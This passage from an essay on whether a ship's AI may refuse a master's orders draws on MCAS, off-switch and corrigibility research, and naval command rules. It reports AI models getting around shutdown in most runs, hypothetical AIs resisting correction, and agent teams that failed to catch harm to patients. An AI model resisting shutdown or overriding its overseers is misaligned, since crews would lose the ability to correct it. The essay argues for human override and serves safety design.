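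Those procedures included two cutout switches that stopped MCAS for good by cutting power to the motor that moved the tail. This also disabled the pilots' electric controls for the tail, leaving them only a hand wheel. The Ethiopian crew used the switches but could not move the tail with the wheel. They apparently turned the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Even if a better-prepared crew would have coped, an override should not disable a tool that people need right after using the override.

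The two aircraft probably had different sensor faults. The sensor on the Lion Air flight was out of adjustment, while the NTSB believes a bird broke the one on the Ethiopian flight. The same software turned both faults into dives. Regulators grounded every MAX worldwide, for 20 months according to Flightradar24. A shipowner with the same refusal software on a hundred ships would likewise have to consider disabling it on all of them after one serious error.

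MCAS was rule-based software that didn't evaluate the pilots' orders, so the accidents don't show how a general AI model would behave. But they show why a system that yields when people correct it must also stay corrected. Boeing's revised MCAS compares both sensors and acts only once for each event.

### What refusals do to command

Officers may also check their own orders less carefully if the AI usually refuses bad ones, and over time they may come to take the lack of a refusal as approval. After an accident, a master could claim that the AI should have refused the order, even though the rules leave the master responsible for the ship.

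Mirsky warns that people may trust a system less when it disobeys in a way that contradicts their intuition, even if the result is good. She also points out that an attacker could exploit a system's ability to disobey. For example, someone who fakes a vessel's position signal might get a ship's AI to refuse a turn away from danger.

She proposes that research begin where people and machines share the same goals, with clearly defined limits on what a machine may do, and that the human designers keep ultimate control. On a crewed ship, the master also needs to be able to take control on the spot, because the designers are ashore and may be asleep when the system refuses.

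### Why a machine might choose to wait

A machine may have a good reason to let people stop it, even if nobody has ordered it to obey. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) showed this with a robot that tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. The robot has a plan whose value to her, *U*, could be positive or negative. It can bypass its off switch and carry out the plan, which yields *U*, switch itself off, which yields 0, or announce the plan and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off.

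If she always decides correctly, the robot gets *U* by waiting when the plan is good and 0 when it is bad. Waiting is never worse than acting alone because it avoids every bad outcome without losing any good ones, and it is strictly better if the plan might turn out either way.

This result holds only if the robot is uncertain about what the person wants and the person is reasonably competent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not give the child an off switch. Two later analyses, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) and *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), also find that a machine too certain of what a fallible person wants has less reason to leave its off switch enabled.

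An example at sea shows how good a master has to be. A ship's software is considering a manoeuvre worth +10 with probability 0.95 and −30 with probability 0.05, compared with not making it. Acting alone brings an average of

0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 30 = 8

Now suppose it asks a master who makes the wrong decision at rate *e*, whether the manoeuvre is good or bad. The master approves a good manoeuvre with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*, so asking brings

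9.5(1 − *e*) − 1.5*e* = 9.5 − 11*e*

This is more than 8 only if *e* is below 1.5/11, or about 14%. A master who errs one time in ten is worth asking because doing so raises the average to 8.4, whereas asking one who errs one time in five lowers it to 7.3.

Most of the loss comes from wrongly rejecting good manoeuvres, because they far outnumber bad ones. A master who approves everything without looking gives a value of exactly 8, the same as having no master. If waiting for an answer lowers the value by more than 1.5, even a perfect master is not worth asking, so the argument that there is no time to ask is sometimes right.

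### When the 95% is wrong

So far, the calculation has assumed that the software's 0.95 is correct. The table shows what happens if it isn't.

| True probability that the manoeuvre is good | Acting alone | Asking a master who errs 20% of the time | Asking is better if the master's error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 9.6 | 7.9 | 3% |
| 0.95 | 8.0 | 7.3 | 14% |
| 0.90 | 6.0 | 6.6 | 25% |
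| 0.80 | 2.0 | 5.2 | 43% |
| 0.70 | −2.0 | 3.8 | 56% |

If the master errs 20% of the time, software that assumes a probability of 0.95 will act alone, because acting alone yields 8 and asking yields 7.3. If the true probability is 0.80, acting alone yields 2 and asking would have yielded 5.2. Acting alone therefore gains 0.7 if 0.95 is correct and loses 3.2 if 0.80 is correct. If these are the only two possibilities, the software should bypass this master only when there is at least an 82% chance that 0.95 is correct.

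A well-designed system would account for the chance that its own estimate is wrong, but it could underestimate that chance. Its overconfidence would also lead it to bypass the person who might have corrected it.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a similar problem over many orders. It compares a robot that carries out every order with one that treats orders as clues to what the person wants and does whatever best fits its estimate. If the second robot's model of the person is accurate, it does at least as well on average, and better when the person makes mistakes, but it must sometimes disobey to gain this advantage.

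The advantage can disappear if the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. In simulations, robots with such gaps disobeyed too often and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. Robots whose models included irrelevant factors were more obedient than necessary but still did well. A ship's AI whose model includes fuel, schedules and traffic, but not an injured passenger, might treat an order to slow down as a mistake.

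Milli and colleagues suggest a test for such gaps. The robot obeys all of the first ten orders and records whether it would have chosen to follow each one, judging from that order alone. If its model is adequate, the answer should nearly always be yes. If the answer is often no, the model is probably missing something and the robot should keep obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders but should "err on the side of obedience" for now. That seems right for ships, where a master often has reasons that sensors can't detect.

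The software may also have information that the master lacks. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), a person and a machine each see only part of the situation, and their best joint strategy sometimes has the machine avoid shutdown even though the person reasons perfectly. Allowing limited communication between them can make the machine defer less. A ship's AI that reads dozens of sensors would often be in this position, so a better display on the bridge might not make it defer more.

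### Accepting correction whatever the estimate

In all these results, deference depends on the machine's own calculation. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, aim instead for a system that accepts correction even when its goals give it a reason not to. Such a system, which they call corrigible, tolerates or helps with attempts to change it or switch it off, and doesn't deceive or manipulate its programmers. It also repairs broken safety measures, or at least reports them, and keeps any new systems it builds correctable.

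A corrigible ship's AI could still refuse an order, but it would not resist an override.

Soares and colleagues argue that uncertainty about goals is not enough. They imagine a machine whose programmers mistakenly gave it the aim of maximising people's internal satisfaction. The machine is uncertain about what produces satisfaction but not about the aim itself, so it would investigate which drugs work best and still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people.

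The reward for shutdown is also difficult to set. If it is too low, the machine gains by preventing anyone from pressing the shutdown button. If it is too high, the machine gains by getting someone to press it, and a ship's AI might do this by frightening the crew. Making the reward the same whether or not someone presses the button removes both incentives in a simple case, but *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that the machine will bypass the button if doing so brings even a trivial benefit.

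Carey also gives a numerical example of why the machine should not decide whether to obey a shutdown order. A programming error reverses a sign in the machine's goals 10% of the time, and in half of those cases the person loses 50. The average loss is 2.5, more than the person can gain in the rest of the game. Adding a shutdown order doesn't help if the faulty machine evaluates it with the same faulty goals. If the machine has to carry out the order whatever it calculates, the person can gain 0.9 on average. This is a good argument for a ship's override that bypasses the AI, although Carey adds that the protection fails if the machine can avoid the situations in which the shutdown button works.

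Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes ranking a system's aims in this order: deference, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. Each aim has enough weight that those below it can't override it. In the ship example, suppose the software earned a bonus of 100 for waiting for the master. Asking would then score at least 98.5, however often the master erred, and acting alone would score at most 10, so the software would wait whether or not its 0.95 figure was right.

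Nayebi proves that such a system is corrigible within his mathematical model, and that the chance of a violation stays limited if the system learns its aims with small errors. Training a general AI model to have these aims is a separate problem. He also shows that a corrigible system need not be beneficial. If a drunk master orders the ship onto a reef and nobody intervenes, a perfectly deferential AI will obey. His guarantee of a good result depends on a vigilant person who stops the machine whenever stopping is better, but the officers of the Royal Majesty did not notice for more than a day that their ship was off course.

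Other researchers want to remove the machine's incentive to stay on. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) offers a way to modify any goal so that the system accepts updates to that goal. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes agents that have no preference about how long they run. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that such agents would not need to be uncertain about their goals.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that shutdown is as hard as these researchers assume. He argues that a request to stop is itself evidence that something is wrong, so a machine that gives any weight to what people want should take it into account. He also objects that Thornley's approach makes systems less useful. In a simple game, an agent trained this way chooses at random between a short run and a longer one that would let it collect more coins. Similarly,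 a ship's AI that is indifferent to how long it runs might not prevent its computer from overheating mid-voyage.

Thorstad also discusses an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 general-purpose AI models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. Three of the models, all since superseded, got around the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Telling them to allow the shutdown cut the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. In a separate test, researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining how to comply.

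Thorstad sees this as a reason to give clear instructions, and the results support him. But even 2% is too high for a ship if the crew can stop the AI only when it cooperates, because they would fail in one emergency out of 50.

### Four policies compared

Suppose the master orders a turn to port, and the software detects a small boat there that the master has not seen. The detection could be correct or a false echo from the waves.

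| Policy | If the boat is real | If it is a false echo |
|---|---|---|
| Always obey | The software can warn the master, but the ship turns towards the boat | The ship turns as ordered |
| Refuse but never resist | The ship holds its course unless the master overrides | The turn is late by the time the master needs to override |
| Act briefly and yield on command | The ship steers away from the boat unless the master cancels | The ship makes an unnecessary manoeuvre until the master cancels |
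| Act on its own judgement | The ship avoids the boat even if the master insists | The master cannot make the turn |

**Always obey** suits an autopilot, which has too little information to second-guess an officer. It is less attractive for a system that can detect the boat. Even an obedient system needs to check who is giving the order. Milli and colleagues point out that a self-driving car should not let a child switch it to manual by accident.

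If an AI may refuse commands but never resist an override, the harm from a mistaken refusal depends mainly on how quickly the crew can take control. At 15 knots, a ship travels about 77 metres if the master needs ten seconds to take the wheel. In three minutes, the time the crews of Manawanui and the McCain spent trying and failing to regain control, it travels almost 1.4 kilometres. An owner should therefore not allow an AI to refuse until the crew have shown, in unannounced drills, that they can override it quickly. Even then, holding the present course is sometimes more dangerous than obeying the command, and the software has to account for that before it refuses.

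Acting briefly goes further, because the software does something nobody ordered. Auto GCAS justifies this when the danger is sudden and obvious and the software makes a single recovery manoeuvre that people have approved in advance. The MAX accidents show that once the crew cancel the manoeuvre, the software must not start it again on the same evidence. A ship's owner could reasonably allow a last-moment turn away from a charted rock on these terms. Letting a general AI model decide both what counts as a danger and how to respond would be much harder to justify.

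Letting the software act on its own judgement gives the best result when it is right and the master is wrong. But it also prevents the master from correcting the software when it is confident and wrong, and the table of probabilities shows how much harm that can do. No ship's AI has a record that would justify letting it act this way with people aboard.

Different functions on the same ship can have different policies. The autopilot might always obey, a route planner might refuse an unsafe plan, and a collision-avoidance system might make one short turn by itself. An owner doesn't need to give the software full authority to cover the case where the whole crew is unconscious, because a system that acts until someone cancels it will still keep the ship away from a rock when nobody is awake to cancel.

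## How a chain of command can deal with a refusal

If an AI may refuse an order but never resist an override, the master must decide how to respond to a refusal, often within minutes. Seafarers already have rules for similar situations between people, which determine who may overrule whom, when a subordinate may disobey, and who is accountable afterwards.

### Who may overrule whom

SOLAS bars the owner, the charterer, the operating company "or any other person" from preventing or restricting a decision that the master judges necessary for safety at sea. Another regulation lets the master refuse cargo to keep the ship secure, and gives safety priority when safety and security rules conflict. IMO's *Measures to Address Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS)* (2024) reprints both and records a working group's agreement that a master can delegate tasks but not this overriding authority.

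Software is not a person, so the ban does not literally cover an AI that blocks the master's order. But the ban does cover the company that installed the AI, and that company would arguably be breaking it if it had set up the AI to resist the master.

A marine pilot boards a ship to guide it through waters the pilot knows better than the master does. The pilot normally gives the helm and engine orders, while the master stays in command and may intervene. Under the STCW Code, the international standard for watchkeeping, an officer who doubts the pilot's actions should ask the pilot about them. If the doubt remains, the officer must call the master and take any necessary action until the master arrives. The pilot is the closest human parallel to a capable navigation system, since both may know more than the person entitled to overrule them.

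The right to intervene does little good if the master hesitates to use it. In November 2007, a pilot was giving the orders on the container ship Cosco Busan when it hit the base of a tower of the San Francisco–Oakland Bay Bridge in thick fog and spilled more than 50,000 gallons of fuel oil. The NTSB faulted both the pilot, whose medication had impaired his thinking, and the master, who had not overseen him effectively. Masters may be just as slow to overrule a machine that is usually right.

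Military personnel must refuse a manifestly unlawful order, one that anyone in their position would recognise as criminal. In June 1918, a German submarine sank the hospital ship Llandovery Castle and then fired on survivors in the lifeboats. In 1921, a German court convicted two of the submarine's officers even though their captain had given the order, because everyone knew that killing people in lifeboats was illegal. The threshold is deliberately high, so an officer who merely thinks an order unwise has to obey it, and one who wrongly believes it is unlawful risks a court martial.

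### Relieving a captain

Article 1088 of *United States Navy Regulations Chapter 10* allows officers to remove their own captain from duty, but only under narrow conditions that few will ever meet. A subordinate needs approval from headquarters or the senior officer present, unless asking is impracticable because of the delay or some other obvious reason.

The U.S. Navy's *United States Navy Regulations* (1990), which have the force of law throughout the service, set conditions for an officer who relieves a captain without approval. The officer must be next in line for command, and it must be obvious that keeping the captain in place would "seriously and irretrievably prejudice the public interests". The officer must also have investigated as fully as circumstances allow and reached a conclusion that a reasonable, prudent and experienced officer would consider unavoidable. Everyone who advised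 relieving the captain shares responsibility for it.

The subordinate must also be certain that the captain is not acting on instructions the subordinate has not seen, a condition that is especially hard for software to meet. An AI that watched its captain steer away from a distress call could not rule out that the captain had received a confidential warning about mines.

Superiors can remove a captain much more easily. When the Navy fires a captain, it almost always cites only a "loss of confidence" and generally doesn't explain further, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy fires captain of a destroyer for loss of confidence*.

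### What carries over to a machine

A ship's AI can do some of what a good subordinate does. It can question an order, alert someone more senior, and refuse a short list of acts that people have ruled out in advance, such as steering at a lifeboat.

The distinction between removing a subordinate and removing a superior should also apply to AI. A master who loses confidence in the AI should be able to take the steering away from it without proving that anything is wrong. The AI should have no power to relieve the master, because it has no place in the line of succession and cannot know everything the master has been told.

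Rank and punishment do not affect an AI as they do a human officer. An officer who relieves a captain risks a career and perhaps prison, so the rest of the crew can assume that the reasons are serious. An AI that refuses an order risks nothing comparable, so the crew can judge its refusal only by its record and the evidence it can show.

Nobody can court-martial an AI for refusing an order, so people have to answer for what it does. The U.S. Navy already treats delegation this way. A captain's responsibility is "absolute", and delegating the details to subordinates does not reduce it (Station HYPO, *U.S. Navy Regulations, 1990*, 2021).

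### One refusal, step by step

The following procedure combines these human practices with the MASS Code. No rulebook sets out the whole procedure. The Code supports most of the steps but never describes an AI that refuses an order.

Suppose a general AI model is navigating a cargo ship at 15 knots at night, with a crew aboard and a shoal three miles ahead. The officer of the watch orders a turn to starboard. The AI declines, reporting that a small vessel is close on that side. The last safe turn is one mile short of the shoal, so the officer has two miles, or eight minutes, to respond.

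The officer calls the master, repeats the order in case the system misheard it, and asks the system why it refused. Under section 10.7 of the Code, software should give operators accurate and understandable feedback, so the answer should include the vessel's bearing and distance. The officer repeats the order only once because a fluent model could keep an officer talking until it is too late to turn safely.

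The officer then checks the answer against something the AI does not control. Section 8.7 calls for people to be able to verify the system's decisions, and the AI's own display is poor evidence for checking them. A separate radar, a lookout with binoculars and the view from the starboard side of the bridge are independent of the AI, but a second screen showing the same processed picture is not. If there is a vessel, the refusal was right, so the officer withdraws the order and avoids the shoal another way, perhaps by slowing down or turning to port.

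The checking has to stop while there is still time to act. Let *T* be the time until the last safe turn, *h* the time needed to take over and steady the ship by hand, and *b* the time needed to get someone to the steering gear if the override fails. The officer can go on checking for

*T* − *h* − *b*

With *T* = 8 minutes, *h* = 2 and *b* = 3, that is three minutes. An officer who left out *b* would allow six minutes and have no second chance if the override failed.

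If the three minutes run out and the officer still can't tell whether the vessel exists, the officer should override anyway. After taking control, the officer doesn't have to make the original turn and can slow the ship while the lookout keeps searching.

The two-minute figure assumes an officer who has been following events. Frizell and Weir (2024), in *Perils of the Human Operator in Maritime Autonomous Systems*, warn that the person who has to step in may have had no part in the task until then, and may have it only as a secondary duty. They apply experience with cars to warships and ran no experiment of their own, but their argument fits an unmanned bridge well. If the officer needs five minutes to take over, *T* − *h* − *b* is zero, so that officer should override the AI on reaching the bridge and ask about the refusal afterwards.

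To override a refusal, the officer operates the independent switch that section 16.5 calls for, announces who has the steering, and watches the rudder indicator to confirm that the rudder moves. Such an announcement would have helped on the McCain, whose crew lost track of which station was steering.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, proposed a similar safeguard for companies in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks* (2026), he wants companies to treat advanced models like powerful insiders who might make mistakes or be compromised, and to ensure that an authorized person can always stop a model mid-task. On a ship, whoever is on watch has to be authorized, because finding someone with the right password could use up the eight minutes. Stopping the model also has to give the steering to a person.

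Once the ship is safe, the master confines the AI to advice. It can still display warnings, since it may be right about something else, but its commands no longer reach the rudder or the engines. A physical or electronic barrier has to block them, because telling the model to stop steering would rely on the obedience that is now in doubt. Under section 8.6, the ship's operating plan should describe how and when the ship changes modes, so the company can include an advice-only mode before the voyage. The company also has to provide enough officers to navigate without the AI until the ship reaches port.

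### Logs, reports and repairs

The crew should save the records before anyone restarts or updates the system. Under section 9.10 of the Code, the ship should be able to protect its data during an incident and retrieve them afterwards. The flag State and accident investigators can ask for the data. The Code also extends the existing requirements for voyage data recorders, the ship's equivalent of an aircraft's black box, to every autonomous ship.

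The Code's minimum storage period of 30 days is too short for some voyages. If an AI refused an order on the second day of a 40-day passage, the ship could delete the record of the refusal on day 32, more than a week before an investigator could come aboard. The crew should copy the record at once to storage that the AI cannot alter.

For a general model, a useful copy contains the order, the refusal and its stated reason, the raw sensor data, every active instruction, and the commands the model sent to other equipment. It should also identify the exact version of the model, and the company should keep that version available. Otherwise investigators can't rerun the situation to find out what caused the refusal.

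The master then reports to the company and, if the system may be defective, to the flag State. SOLAS requires the master or owner to report, at the earliest opportunity, any defect that affects the ship's safety, and also to inform the port authorities if the ship is in a foreign port. A correct refusal is not a defect, but a master who can't yet tell whether the refusal was correct should report it.

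A repair may need approval too. IMO calls for an additional survey after major changes, which can include updates that affect the stability or security of the software. The company should also re-evaluate the operating plan whenever the ship's software changes. After a developer sends a patch, the AI should get the steering back only when investigators have found the cause, the necessary checks are complete and the master agrees.

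### If the override fails

If the rudder doesn't follow the wheel, the crew should cut power to the AI's connection with the steering without first working out whether the AI is resisting or a relay has stuck. If that doesn't work, someone has to steer from the steering gear compartment, on orders from the bridge. SOLAS already requires crews to practise emergency steering at least once every three months.

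Meanwhile, the officer on the bridge slows the ship if that is safe, warns nearby vessels by radio and switches on two red lights, one above the other. These lights signal that the ship cannot manoeuvre as it should. The IMO also wants an alert if a ship leaves its operational envelope and cannot enter a fallback state.

Steering drills usually begin with the order to go to the steering gear compartment. On a ship with an AI, some drills should begin with an override that does nothing, so that the crew learn how long they take to give up on it. That delay is part of *b*, and three minutes may be too short an estimate.

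### If the master is the problem

If the captain of an American warship dies or falls ill, the executive officer takes over. Next in line is the next eligible officer aboard. On a merchant ship, the chief mate takes over. Software does not need to choose the new commander, but it can detect that nobody is responding and call the next person. Bridge watch alarms already do this. If the officer on watch does not react, the alarm sounds in the cabin of the master or another officer, and then where more of the crew will hear it.

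A master ashore who loses the connection to the ship is harder to replace. In the IMO working group, one delegation suggested that a qualified person aboard should take on the master's tasks until the link returns, but another thought qualifications alone were not enough. The MASS Code avoids most of this difficulty by keeping the master aboard any ship that carries people.

In March 2015, the co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525 deliberately crashed the aircraft in the Alps, killing all 150 people aboard. He locked the captain out of the cockpit and set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet, which it did until the aircraft hit the ground. Software that could refuse commands might have rejected the setting, but unless it also resisted manual control, the co-pilot could still have flown the aircraft down by hand. The captain might have stopped him if the cockpit door had not been reinforced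 to keep out hijackers.

If a ship's master overrides the AI's refusal when lives are at stake, the AI could sound an alarm in the other officers' cabins. The master would keep control, but the chief mate could come to the bridge and judge whether the master was fit to command. This would do little good if the ship were two minutes from a reef, and the alarm would have to be rare enough that the officers would still respond to it.

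A master is more likely to be honestly mistaken than malicious. The other officers can object and the AI can keep its warning on the screen, but the master still decides.

A master who overrides the AI knows that, after an accident, investigators will find its objection in the logs. Some masters might therefore follow the AI against their own judgement to protect themselves. A company that disciplined masters for every override would make this worse, and might be restricting their judgement in a way that SOLAS forbids. Company reviews should examine wrong refusals that masters accepted as closely as correct refusals that they overrode.

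### When several AI agents share the work

A ship might use one AI agent for the route, another for the engines and a third for the cargo. If the route agent declined a plan, another agent might carry out part of it anyway. Each agent might also leave it to the others to object.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found this kind of diffusion of responsibility in teams of software agents. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs below a limit, but it could not do both. A manager agent divided the work among eight others. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for a single agent's.

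Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it would harm patients, and try to fix it. Across the five models tested, those three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the difference between single agents and teams.

Telling the agents to pass safety concerns up to the manager did not close the gap. Naming one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the work, helped with some models but was less consistent with others. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with written safety requirements. On a second task, recommending news articles, the gaps were smaller, but even the combined remedy left one model's team about eight points behind.

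All five models came from Anthropic and none of the tasks involved a vehicle, so the results are only suggestive for ships. They suggest that a reporting line is not enough unless someone is responsible for checking the whole plan. On a ship, a lead agent could check the plan and hold back the other agents while it alerted the master. It should not be as free to act on its own judgment as the safety lead was in the experiment, because the master must be able to overrule it like any other agent.

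### When the authorities disagree

Suppose the ship reaches port and the developer concludes that the refusal was correct. The company wants the AI to steer again, but the master does not. The three are deciding different questions, so each can be right within limits.

| Who | What they can decide | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Master | What the ship does now, and whether the AI keeps steering | Has to answer for the decision afterwards |
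| Company | Which system to install and what standing instructions to give it | May not restrict the master's decisions on safety |
| Flag State | Whether the ship may use the system at all | Can seldom act within the minutes that an emergency allows |
| Developer | How the model behaves, and when to update or withdraw it | Has no authority over the ship |

During the voyage, the master's decision should prevail. In port, the flag State can keep the system out of use even if the master and the company both trust it. The developer's explanation is useful evidence, but the developer has a commercial interest in defending its product.

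Orders from ashore can also conflict with safety. A government might tell ships to disconnect from a supplier that hackers have compromised, just when a master needs the connection to get through a storm. If the instruction is a security requirement, under SOLAS the master must do what is needed for safety, take temporary security measures if necessary, and inform the flag State immediately.

### Control from outside the ship

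A ship can also lose its AI because of a decision that has nothing to do with the voyage. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026). They returned on 1 July, after 19 days, which is longer than many ocean crossings. A ship that used one of these models over a satellite link could have lost it in mid-ocean, and the master would have had no way to restore it.

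The developer's influence over an AI can also be a concern. On 25 September 2026, a US federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. The dispute began when Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

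The law is still unsettled. In August, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The Next Web reports in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) that Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear its case.

Neither case involved a ship, but a shipowner should plan for both dangers. A copy of the model kept aboard would still work if the satellite link failed or the developer changed its own version, but the owner could still be legally ordered to stop using the copy. The owner should have updates installed only in port, after any survey they require. The crew should regularly navigate without the AI, because they may have to do so at short notice for reasons no one aboard can change.

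### Who is liable

The MASS Code does not settle who pays if a refusal, or the override of one, ends in an accident. Leite Neves da Luz points out that it also leaves open to whom the law attributes the software's actions. He expects that how flag States apply the Code will influence what the industry considers reasonable, which could matter when a court judges a master's decision. The IMO working group left any liability questions about lost connections to the IMO's Legal Committee.

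A claimant might blame the master for overriding a correct refusal or accepting a wrong one, the company for poor training, or the developer for a faulty model. Under section 10.5 of the Code, software should be traceable to whoever developed, deployed or operated it. Traceability helps a claimant find the developer but does not make the developer liable.

An injured passenger might recover more money from the software developer than from the shipowner. An international convention lets shipowners cap their liability for most accidents. The cap also protects people for whose acts the owner is responsible, but it is unclear whether that includes a software developer. A revised European Union directive could make claims against developers easier, because it treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Only individuals can claim compensation under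 the directive, so an owner could not use it to recover the value of a lost ship.

Criminal liability raises a similar problem. After a collision on the high seas, Article 97 of the law of the sea convention allows only the flag State or the accused person's own country to prosecute the master or anyone else "in the service of the ship". This protection would probably cover a remote operator but not an engineer who trained the model two years earlier, so the engineer could be prosecuted in a country that could not prosecute the master.
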